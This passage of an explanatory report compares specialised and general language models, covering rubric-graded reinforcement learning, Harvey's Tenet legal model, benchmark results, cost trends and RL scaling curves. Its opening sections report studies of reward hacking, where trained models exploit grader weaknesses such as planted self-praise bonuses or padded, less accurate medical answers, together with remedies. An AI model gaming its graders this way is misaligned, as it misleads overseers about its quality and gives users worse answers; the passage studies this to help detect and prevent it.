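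With the weak grader, the training score rose steeply while the marks given by the frontier models levelled off. Early in the medical run, the frontier models unanimously rejected 39% of the credits the model had newly gained from this grader, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving credit when only half of a two-part criterion was met, for example when a memo gave the notice period but not the date it ends.

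A better grader did not fix the second problem. The frontier models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing what a medical answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead, so the model learned to write long answers that mentioned everything. Its score on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, kept rising throughout, so that test did not reveal the problem. All the judges were models, and doctors might value completeness more than the frontier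 models did. The team also ran each setup only once.

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which weaknesses a grader has. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known ones. They gave a 4B Qwen model a bonus for one irrelevant feature at a time, such as praising its own answer. The model learned to exploit six of the eight planted biases, starting after 68 to 478 training steps. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

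A partial remedy is to make the target less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the problem with an 8B model. On medical questions outside the training set, the training grader's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. They then removed a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, using the same subset for every rollout in a group so that the scores stayed comparable. On science questions, this raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. But the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy. The peaks differed much less than the late averages, so a team that can occasionally check with a stronger grader could get most of the benefit by stopping early.

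Most of this evidence comes from small models answering single questions. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and few used models above 32B parameters. They found no training studies of grading errors on long tasks that use tools, the kind of work companies now want specialists to do.

### How Harvey trained Tenet

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, described a training run of this kind in August 2026. Its first model, Tenet, started from Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to 新智元's *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is almost ninety times the size of a 32B model.

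Harvey used about 1,750 environments, each with an instruction of around 50 words, a client's files and an expert rubric averaging 50 criteria. The material combined synthetic, public and expert-written data, and Harvey says none of it came from customers. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that lawyers invented disputes and case files and graded how well models reasoned about them.

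The environments have the same structure as Harvey's public test, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one LAB task. A fictional company is about to be sold for $458 million, and the model must find every contract that the sale would affect. The files include eight important contracts among less relevant papers. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. To meet one criterion, the report must mention that a licence stops being exclusive after the sale. To meet a harder one, it must give the total financial exposure across all the agreements.

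In training, the model searched the files, read documents and saved its finished work, sometimes over more than 1,000 turns. Kimi 2.6, another model in the Kimi family, graded the results. Harvey had also tried heavier frontier models as graders, but chose Kimi 2.6 for its combination of quality and efficiency. The reward was the share of criteria met plus a term for the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for meeting every criterion.

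To guard against the problems described above, Harvey graded nearly tied groups a second time, so that small inconsistencies in grading would not turn into large advantages. It also gave a slight preference to shorter documents within each group, which discourages the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

Each update used 64 rollouts, eight for each of eight tasks. Harvey made 150 updates per pass through the training data, using more than 10,000 rollouts. It trained only a rank-64 LoRA adapter. A small adapter restricts training less here than in continued pretraining, because scores carry little information. Even at 10 bits per score, 10,000 rollouts supply only 100,000 bits, whereas the German medical text in the previous section contained billions.

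The run took two months on about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or roughly 220,000 chip-hours if they never stopped. Rollouts vary greatly in length, so the system ran many at once and trained on each group as it finished, without waiting for the slowest. The model might have changed slightly since the group started. To correct for this, the trainer compared the probabilities that the current and earlier versions of the model assigned to the same text, and limited how much any mismatch could affect the update. GRPO makes this comparison token by token. Harvey used a variant called GSPO, which makes it for the whole response. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as better founded because the score also applies to the whole response.

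Fireworks AI, which provided the training platform, says that the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. If the mismatch grows too large, the reward collapses. Fireworks built the two programs together to prevent this.

### All-pass grading

LAB counts a task as complete only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because the missing two could change the deal. That standard is fair for work that goes straight to a client but harsh for a first draft, because a missing date that a supervising lawyer might add in a minute fails the task just as a missed liability does.

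All-pass grading also affects how scores change. If a task has 50 criteria and the model meets each one independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Criteria met | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |

A model that improves from 80% to 90% accuracy halves its errors, but its all-pass score stays close to zero. Improving from 95% to 99% raises that score by 53 points.

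Real criteria aren't independent, because failures cluster in the harder tasks. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a third-party run of LAB's 120 held-out tasks, the leading model in November 2026 met 96.3% of criteria and completed 27.1% of tasks. Independence would predict about 15%. But models can still meet most criteria while completing few tasks. When Artificial Analysis tested 28 models on its own version of LAB in July (*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026), most met a majority of the criteria, yet 13 completed no tasks.

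A single bad criterion can also make a task impossible. In its November version of the test, Vals AI dropped 17 criteria that no model could meet. If each belonged to a different task, they had made 14% of the tasks impossible.

### What Tenet gained

The table gives the results Harvey and Fireworks AI reported. The two LAB rows count completed tasks, and the other rows use each test's own scoring.

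| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, held-out tasks | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, held-out tasks | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| PRBench, hard subset | 36.0% | 36.8% |

Tenet completed almost twice as many LAB tasks as Kimi K3, an increase of 9 percentage points. If the criteria were independent, a rise from 95.6% to 96.8% of criteria met would be enough to produce this increase. The average task would then contain about 1.6 mistakes instead of 2.2, a reduction of 27%. That is a useful improvement, but a smaller one than the near-doubling of completed tasks suggests.

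Tenet cost $5.92 per LAB task, slightly more than Kimi K3 at $5.62. But Tenet completed a larger share of the tasks, so it cost less per completed task, at about $30 compared with $52 for Kimi K3.

The exact size of the gain is uncertain. With 120 tasks, and treating the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so the increase is just under two standard errors. Comparing the models task by task could give a more precise estimate. Vals AI also ran the Kimi K3 test, while Harvey ran the Tenet test with a slightly modified harness. The smaller gain on contracts is weak evidence, since 2 points on a 50-task test is one task.

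LAB is also the test most like Tenet's training. APEX Agents and Redline Bench come from other companies, and Tenet saw neither in training, so gains on them are better evidence of general learning. But on APEX Agents, Kimi K3 scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it in the same harness as Tenet, so the harness accounts for 8.7 of the 15.2 points gained and the training for 6.5. The Redline Bench gain of 6.2 points is easier to attribute to training, because Tenet ran in that test's standard harness.

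The change on PRBench's hard subset, which tests professional reasoning in law and finance, was not statistically significant. Fireworks also reports no significant losses on tests of legal knowledge. So the training seems to have made Tenet better at long assignments without teaching it much more law.

It is less clear how much of the improvement a lawyer would notice. LAB's standard protocol uses two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and neither graded Tenet during training, so it is unlikely that Tenet is just exploiting quirks of Kimi 2.6. But LAB and Redline Bench both grade against rubrics, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, scores on a rubric-based test kept rising while judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. In the most informative test, lawyers would compare drafts from Tenet and Kimi K3 without a rubric and without knowing which model wrote which.

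## How far ahead are specialised systems, and for how long?

Harvey compared Tenet mainly with Kimi K3, the model it is built on. A law firm choosing software also needs to know whether a specialised model beats the best general model, and whether it will still do so next year. General models have overtaken several prominent specialised models since 2023, usually within a year. Small models specialised for one high-volume task have fared better, partly because they compete on price and speed as well as quality.

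### Specialists that general models overtook

In March 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg introduced a 50-billion-parameter model it had trained on a mix of financial and general text. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that the model beat three general models of the time on four of five public finance tests and came second on the fifth. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran GPT-4 on the same tests and added the scores of small models, each trained for one test.

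| Test (scores out of 100) | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about earnings reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Sentiment of news and microblogs | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Classifying headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every test except one on finding names, which had only 98 examples. The financial training may still have helped, because BloombergGPT had beaten general models of its own generation, including one more than three times its size. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have won because it was larger.

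The small models did better than BloombergGPT, beating GPT-4 by 9 points on headlines and 26 on names. But their performance depended heavily on their training data. The model that found names scored 82.7 after training on similar agreements, but only 17.2 after training on general text.

In medicine, the leading specialised model was Google's Med-PaLM 2, which was the general model PaLM 2 with further training on medical questions. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five worked examples in its prompt. In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its parameters (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*).

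Medprompt, a prompting method, first has GPT-4 answer the exam's training questions and explain its reasoning, then keeps the explanations that led to correct answers. For each new question, a search program finds the five most similar training questions and adds them to the prompt with their explanations. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer is used. This takes five calls per question, while Med-PaLM 2 needed up to 44. GPT-4 scored higher with explanations it had written itself (86.9%) than with ones clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8%).

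The prompts contain nothing specific to medicine, and the method helped about as much in fields such as accounting and law. But it needed the exam's training questions and their answers, so GPT-4 overtook Med-PaLM 2 only after being somewhat specialised itself, through the prompt instead of the parameters.

OpenAI overtook its own specialised programming system, o1-ioi. It built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, by giving its general model o1 more reinforcement learning on code. Engineers then added a hand-designed search strategy. The system split each problem into its subtasks and wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on 256 test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025),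 the system scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human field. Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156.

OpenAI later ran its next general model, o3, on the same problems. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI used a much simpler selection rule, submitting the 50 attempts out of 1,024 that had used the most computation. On Codeforces, a contest website, o1 was rated 1673, o1-ioi reached 2214 with its full strategy, and o3 reached 2724.

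OpenAI had trained o3 with far more reinforcement learning, so this case is weak evidence against extra training on code. It does count against the hand-built strategy, part of which o3 had learned in training. On hard problems, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program to check its faster program's answers.

Specialised systems have since retaken the lead in this contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip company NVIDIA that scored 535.4 at IOI 2026, in an unofficial run under the contestants' time limits. The best human scored 498.27. Much of the system's strength probably comes from search. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version scored 304 with a single attempt and 502 after five rounds of submitting programs and revising them based on the results. The general model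 GLM 5.2 did better with a single attempt, scoring 396. The main results apply the revision method only to NVIDIA's own models, so they don't show whether GLM 5.2 would also have won with it.

### What happened to Harvey's 2024 model

Harvey had tried to build a specialised legal model before Tenet. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, OpenAI and Harvey added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of US case law to a custom model in 2024. Lawyers at ten large firms preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time, usually because they were longer and more complete.

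In August 2024, Harvey published its own test. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) reports that Harvey's proprietary models scored 74% on average, meaning they produced roughly that share of a finished, lawyer-quality piece of work. GPT-4o scored 61%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* (2024).

By May 2025 this lead was gone. Harvey (2025) announced that it would offer models from Anthropic and Google, and reported that seven models now outperformed "the originally benchmarked Harvey system". Sacra's investment research report *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025) goes further. It reports that general models from every major developer beat Harvey's fine-tuned legal model, and that this pushed the company to stop presenting itself as a builder of legal models.

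Harvey's own post claims less than that. It never mentions the case-law model, and case-law research made up only 8.5% of the benchmark's litigation tasks. It also describes the seven models running inside Harvey's systems, with adjustments for each model, but Google (2025) says that Harvey tested them through their ordinary programming interfaces and that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview led with 85.02%. So Harvey's 13-point lead disappeared within nine months, but no public evidence shows that a general model beat the case-law model at case-law research.

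### Specialists in 2026

Thomson Reuters has made the most ambitious recent attempt to reach the frontier by specialising. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026) describes how the company adapted the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B for law, tax and journalism. The team updated all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, and avoided large-scale distillation. The work took three months from the first experiments with that base model. It involved at most three dozen engineers and scientists and no more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips.

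The final training run cost less than $450,000, about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole programme, including staff, experts and outside suppliers. Most of the $40 million was spent over much longer than three months, on research and software that the company can reuse. A firm starting from nothing should therefore not expect to do the same for $450,000.

Thomson averaged 78.5% over 24 tests, compared with 73.0% for its base model. Most of the gain came from three of them.

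| Test | Base model | Thomson | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | +45.8 |
| Long context | 53.0 | 75.3 | +22.3 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 | +15.1 |
| Average of the other 21 tests | 75.1 | 77.4 | +2.3 |

These three gains make up 83 of the 131 points that Thomson gained. The first two mostly repaired weaknesses. The base model scored 53.0 on long context, far below every other model in the comparison. Snowdon, a version of the same base that the team retrained to change its values, scored 74.6 on that test, so legal training probably wasn't needed for the improvement. Thomson's average is almost 3 points above Kimi K3's, but without the political-neutrality test the two are nearly level, at 77.7% and 77.6%.

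The legal improvement is smaller but fairly consistent. All ten legal scores rose, by an average of 4.1 points excluding Harvey's benchmark. That brought Thomson to 78.4% on law, level with Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.3%. Coding fell from 43.9% to 39.9%, factuality by 2.5 points and robustness by 6.4. These losses are modest compared with the forgetting Thomson Reuters saw in its earlier fine-tuning, but the team's claim to have almost completely eliminated the problem is slightly overstated.

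The team also says that its training makes up for as much as seven months of progress at the leading developers. It considers the base model roughly equal to the frontier of November 2025, and Thomson's average is higher than those of some models released in June 2026, such as Claude Sonnet 5. But Sonnet 5 was not the best model available, since Opus 4.8 averaged 79.5%, a point above Thomson. The 24-test comparison also leaves out Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seven-month estimate depends on Thomson's average, which its political neutrality results raise considerably.

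Human judgements were more favourable to Thomson. Experts preferred its answers to GPT-5.6 Sol's in 54% of comparisons and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 33%, with the rest tied. On legal questions the split was 57% to 33%. These figures come from Thomson Reuters itself, but expert preferences reflect what a lawyer would notice better than an average over 24 tests does.

Models specialised for education have done less well. In *ELBench*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared seven general models with two versions of InnoSpark, a large model with extra training for teaching. On practical teaching tasks, such as planning lessons and tutoring a simulated student, the InnoSpark versions scored 87.5% and 87.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 94.6%, but two of the general models scored lower than InnoSpark. On broader educational judgement, the InnoSpark models came last.

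Jiang and colleagues say that general models matched or passed the specialists' education scores within months of their release, through ordinary updates. They don't publish scores over time to support this, and the practical teaching module has only 45 items. They also didn't test the model InnoSpark was built from, so the specialist training may have helped a base model that was older and weaker than its rivals.

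Their explanation is plausible, however. Much teaching material is public and probably already in the general models' training data. Good educational judgement is also hard to train for, because it has no answer key. They expect specialised systems to stay ahead for longer in areas such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result.

A general model can also catch up with a specialised one by looking things up. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) asked models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. It compared Gemma, a general model with 27 billion parameters, to its medical version, MedGemma. A panel of AI judges scored each conclusion from 0 to 5.

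| What the model received | Gemma | MedGemma | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Title and the right study abstracts | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |
| Title and five search results per query | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Title and ten search results per query | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |

Ha and colleagues conclude that supplying documents largely cancels the benefit of medical training. Their results fit this conclusion when the model gets exactly the right abstracts, because MedGemma's lead is then smaller than the margin of error on either score. But with five search results per query, some of them irrelevant, MedGemma kept about three-quarters of its lead. Medical training may help a model ignore irrelevant results, but the lead was smaller with ten results, so this could also be noise. A hospital would have to rely on search results, because nobody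 would have picked out the right abstracts in advance.

The choice of general model mattered more than the medical training. Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 2.90 with no documents, higher than MedGemma did in any of the four conditions.

### How long should a lead last?

A simple calculation makes these cases easier to compare. Suppose specialising adds b points to a model's score, and general models improve by g points a month on the same test. If the specialist starts from the best general model and never changes, its lead lasts

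L = b / g

months. A bonus of five points against general progress of one point a month lasts five months. If the team repeats its training on each new general model, it can regain the bonus every time. In this example the general model starts at 80.

| Month | Best general model | Specialist, built once | Specialist, rebuilt every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| 3 | 83 | 85 | 88 |
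| 5 | 85 | 85 | 88 |
| 6 | 86 | 85 | 91 |

Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), published 17 months after the benchmark's first results, reports that general models' scores rose from about 60% to 90%. At that rate, about 1.7 points a month, Harvey's 13-point lead should have lasted roughly seven or eight months. Harvey reported that it had lost the lead after eight and a half months.

The agreement is partly luck, because progress wasn't steady. Scores rose on average by nearly 3 points a month until May 2025, when Gemini reached 85%, and then by about half a point a month until February 2026. Scores tend to rise more slowly near a test's maximum, so a small lead there may last longer than the formula suggests.

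The formula also assumes that the team starts from the best general model and finishes at once. In practice, most companies can train only open-weight models, which are usually some months behind, and the training takes time as well. If the base model is k months behind the frontier and the work takes d months, the lead at release is

b − g(k + d)

If the base model is two months behind the frontier and specialising it takes three months, the five-point bonus is gone by the day of release. Rebuilding doesn't help, because each new version also starts with no lead. Thomson is a real example. Its makers estimate that its training was worth up to seven months of general progress, but its base model matched the frontier of November 2025 and the report came out nine months later. Thomson was slightly behind the best general models on the 24-test average, as those figures would predict.

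The assumption that the bonus stays the same on a stronger base is also uncertain, because results from Ficek and colleagues suggest that it may shrink. Their training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 Olympiad problems from 21.7% to 48.5%, a gain of nearly 27 points. The 550-billion-parameter model started at 45.5% and gained only 5 points. The comparison isn't clean, because the larger model received much less training and no reinforcement learning for code. Still, it finished ahead of the smaller one, so a team that can afford to run a stronger base may do better to switch to it than to keep improving a weak one.

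Whether regular rebuilding makes sense also depends on what has to be paid for again. If Thomson Reuters can reuse its data, graders and software, the next version may cost closer to $450,000 than $40 million. The company also expects later rounds to be faster. Harvey has already changed base models once, from Kimi 2.6, which it trained for legal work early in 2026, to Kimi K3 for Tenet.

Finally, general models may not be improving at the task at all. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from the investment firm Bridgewater, reports that GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 on the firm's internal financial tasks but was only marginally more accurate. If g is close to zero, even a small bonus could last for years. Two versions of one model are too few to establish a trend, but this possibility is central to the argument for specialising at the level of a single firm.

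### Will general models absorb the gains?

In *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2026) argues that tasks that look narrow often depend on wide experience. Someone who labels emails or looks for intruders on a network does it better if they also understand people, businesses and software. He expects organisations to use general models of various sizes rather than custom ones, and to supply whatever each task needs in the prompt. He also expects general models to keep getting cheaper.

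The contract assistant shows why this is persuasive. Judging whether a liability cap is acceptable may require knowledge of how the supplier's industry works and what usually goes wrong. A thousand labelled clauses won't provide that knowledge, but a better general model may already have it.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) makes a more general version of this argument. He writes that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have won by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation available were fixed, so they put effort into using human knowledge that more computation later makes unnecessary. The hand-built strategy of o1-ioi fits this description well.

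Sutton's argument applies less clearly to training on a firm's own data. Reinforcement learning on legal tasks is itself a general method that uses computation. A model also can't use more computation to learn how a particular company settled its last dispute if the training data has no record of it.

Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) make the strongest case for specialised models in *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟* (Do smaller AI models threaten the big technology companies?), a Financial Times analysis from July 2026, but they accept that these models have a poor record. Earlier models that were claimed to match the frontier often matched only its previous generation. Harvey's training improved Kimi 2.6 by almost 40% and brought it to frontier level at an eleventh of the cost, but Anthropic had released a better model a few days before the results came out.

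They argue that a model trained for one firm could differ from a model trained for a whole profession. Their main example is Bridgewater, whose model made almost 30% fewer errors than the best frontier model on tasks that reflect its investors' judgement. General models learn law and medicine from public text, but they can't learn judgements that a firm has never published.

A firm could instead put its private knowledge in the prompt or let a general model search its files. MedMeta suggests that this can remove much of a specialist's lead. But it works only for knowledge that someone has written down, and Bridgewater's investors couldn't get any frontier model above 80% with written instructions. *Small but mighty* (2026), by the law firm CMS, similarly describes document lookup as effective at smaller scales but more of an add-on than a change in how the model generalises.

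The other reply is that AI developers can buy the expertise. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor note that the large AI companies are already hiring knowledge workers to supply it for training. This could teach a general model how a good investor thinks, though not necessarily how Bridgewater's investors think. For most firms, general professional skill may matter more than the firm's own methods, in which case private data would keep a specialised model ahead on only a small part of the work.

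There is little evidence so far of a lasting firm-level lead. Bridgewater's result dates from June 2026, and The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that both companies behind the result have products to sell. A fair test would run each new frontier model on the same private tasks for a year or two. Until someone publishes such a test, companies have good reason to expect a longer lead from private data, but they can't tell how much longer.

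Companies' recent choices fit a middle position. The research firm Forrester lists several companies, including the insurer Travelers, that have recently released specialised versions of open-weight models. Over a similar period, Databricks stopped work on its own general model because of the cost, and ServiceNow stopped updating its model in favour of other developers' models. These firms seem to have decided to let others improve general models and then adapt the results, which is cheaper than Bloomberg's approach and lets them change base models when a better one appears.

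### Staying cheaper

A specialised system that loses its lead in quality can still be worth having if it costs less. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Airbnb engineers Gibson and Elmalaha describe a system that checks user content for breaches of the company's pricing and payment rules before it is published. The system receives thousands of requests a minute and must answer each within 200 milliseconds.

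The engineers fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Gemma4-E2B, on hundreds of thousands of examples. Its F1 score on 10,000 held-out examples rose from 0.563 to 0.902. GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, which gives an F1 of about 0.88. With a longer prompt, the leading general models gained 1 to 3 points and roughly matched the specialist. The scoring slightly favoured the specialist, because its F1 was calculated at whichever cut-off score worked best on the test examples, while most general models gave a single yes-or-no answer.

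The two are therefore about equal in quality, but the specialist usually answers in 35 milliseconds, compared with about 900 for GPT-6.1 Sol. At Airbnb's volume, it also costs about a hundredth as much to run. The specialist runs on one rented chip, which costs the same whether it is busy or idle, whereas general models are billed by the request, so the general models are cheaper below 15 to 30 requests a minute. These figures leave out the cost of labelling the examples and building the system.

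But the price of a given level of general performance is falling fast. Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI, in his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, puts the fall at between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. One of his examples is the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall of roughly 5 to 10 times a year, and cites earlier work in which the price fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another.

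The time it takes for general models to match a specialised system on cost depends on the current gap and how fast their costs fall. If the specialised system is c times cheaper today and its cost stays the same, while general models become f times cheaper each year, the gap closes after ln(c) / ln(f) years. The table applies this formula to Airbnb's 100-fold cost advantage and to a 10-fold advantage, which is roughly what Onit reported for its contract model.

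| Yearly fall in general models' price | 100-fold advantage lasts | 10-fold advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 3.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 5-fold | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 24.5-fold | 1.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 900-fold | 0.7 years | 0.3 years |

If prices fall 10-fold a year, Airbnb's cost advantage would outlast Harvey's 2024 lead in quality by more than a year. If they fall 900-fold, the top of Cottier's range, the advantage would disappear in about eight months. It could last longer than the table suggests, because some of the improvements that make general models cheaper also help Airbnb. Developers are learning to fit more ability into smaller models, which Airbnb can fine-tune, and cheaper chips reduce the cost of running its own system. A general model that matched the specialist's price would still have to answer within 200 milliseconds.

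These price falls are also less relevant to work where buyers always want the best. Airbnb needs a fixed standard of accuracy, and these estimates measure the price of a fixed standard. A law firm working on a large sale may want the strongest model available each year, whose price may not fall at all. In that market, a cheap specialised model has to keep up in quality as well.

The cost argument for specialised models is already weak at low volumes. With requests as short as Airbnb's, a company needs nearly 8 million a year, or 15 a minute day and night, before running its own specialist saves money. If general models became 10 times cheaper while chip rental stayed the same, it would need about 80 million a year.

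## Do the gains shrink as more training is added?

A team whose specialised model is losing its lead can try training it for longer. A scaling curve, which plots performance against the amount of training, shows how much this helps. The horizontal axis usually shows compute, the total amount of arithmetic, which researchers often count in chip-hours. This axis is normally logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor.

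A logarithmic axis can make slowing progress look steady. Suppose the contract assistant gains 6 points every time the legal department multiplies its training budget by ten. The graph is a straight line, but the 6 points gained by going from $10,000 to $100,000 cost an extra $90,000, and the next 6 cost an extra $900,000, so the gain per dollar keeps shrinking. Progress stays steady only if the team's budget keeps multiplying or the price of training falls fast enough to make up the difference. If the line also bends towards a ceiling, even a fast-growing budget eventually stops helping.

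For next-token training, researchers usually fit a power law, which does bend:

performance = A − D/Cᴮ

Here C is compute, A is the ceiling, and D and B are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. If B is 0.3, ten times as much compute halves the remaining distance to the ceiling. A model 20 points below its ceiling would gain 10 points from the first tenfold increase, 5 from the second and 2.5 from the third.

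### The S-shaped curve of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to follow a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on finding out which one. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held out from the same collection. The formula that fitted best was

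R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The table shows two invented training recipes that both start at 0.2 with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 100, and the second has a ceiling of 0.7 and a midpoint of 200. The last column extends a straight line through the first recipe's early scores.

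| Compute | First recipe | Second recipe | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

With the first recipe, the score rises by 0.16 from 10 to 100 and by another 0.16 from 100 to 1,000, but by only 0.03 from 1,000 to 10,000. A team that stopped measuring at 1,000 would have seen a straight line and might have expected a score of 0.73 at 10,000. Comparing the two recipes at 100 would also have led a team to choose the worse one.

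Khatri and colleagues tested whether the formula could predict a stall. They fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a long run, then continued the run to 100,000. The formula predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to nearly the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve everything.

Some other runs have not levelled off so far. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compares the S-curve with a straight line on two training runs of a 14B Qwen model. It fits both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continues training to step 350, which nearly doubles the compute. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. The paper also cites Meta's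 report that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose in a straight line. But the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so these results can't rule out a ceiling with more training.

### What raises the ceiling?

The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so a ceiling describes one training setup rather than the limit for any model in that field. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling most clearly by switching to a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, which had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8B model's performance with only a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Allowing the 8B model to write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. Using more problems in each update also raised the ceiling.

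Some technical choices appeared to matter just as much. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because it reduced the same software mismatch that Fireworks AI worked to prevent in Tenet's training. GSPO, the variant Harvey used, had a higher ceiling than DAPO. Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages or keep the chips busy, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

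However, this division is less firm than it looks. When the team combined the best choices into one recipe and then removed them one at a time, the ceiling hardly moved. Even the more precise last layer made little difference to the 8B model in this test. The results for model size and answer length are more useful to developers of specialist models, because the team obtained them using the full recipe. A developer that has tuned its training software well probably has more to gain from a better base model than from further tuning.

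### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

One explanation for the ceiling is that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce. In that case, a specialist's gains will stall once it reliably does what its base model could do occasionally.

Researchers test this with best-of-k, also called pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success, that chance is

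1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the untrained contract assistant has a 5% chance of writing an acceptable memo for each of two difficult suppliers. Training raises this to 90% for the first supplier and lowers it to zero for the second. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 64 attempts per supplier, the untrained model writes at least one acceptable memo 96% of the time on average, and the trained model only 50%, because it never succeeds with the second supplier.

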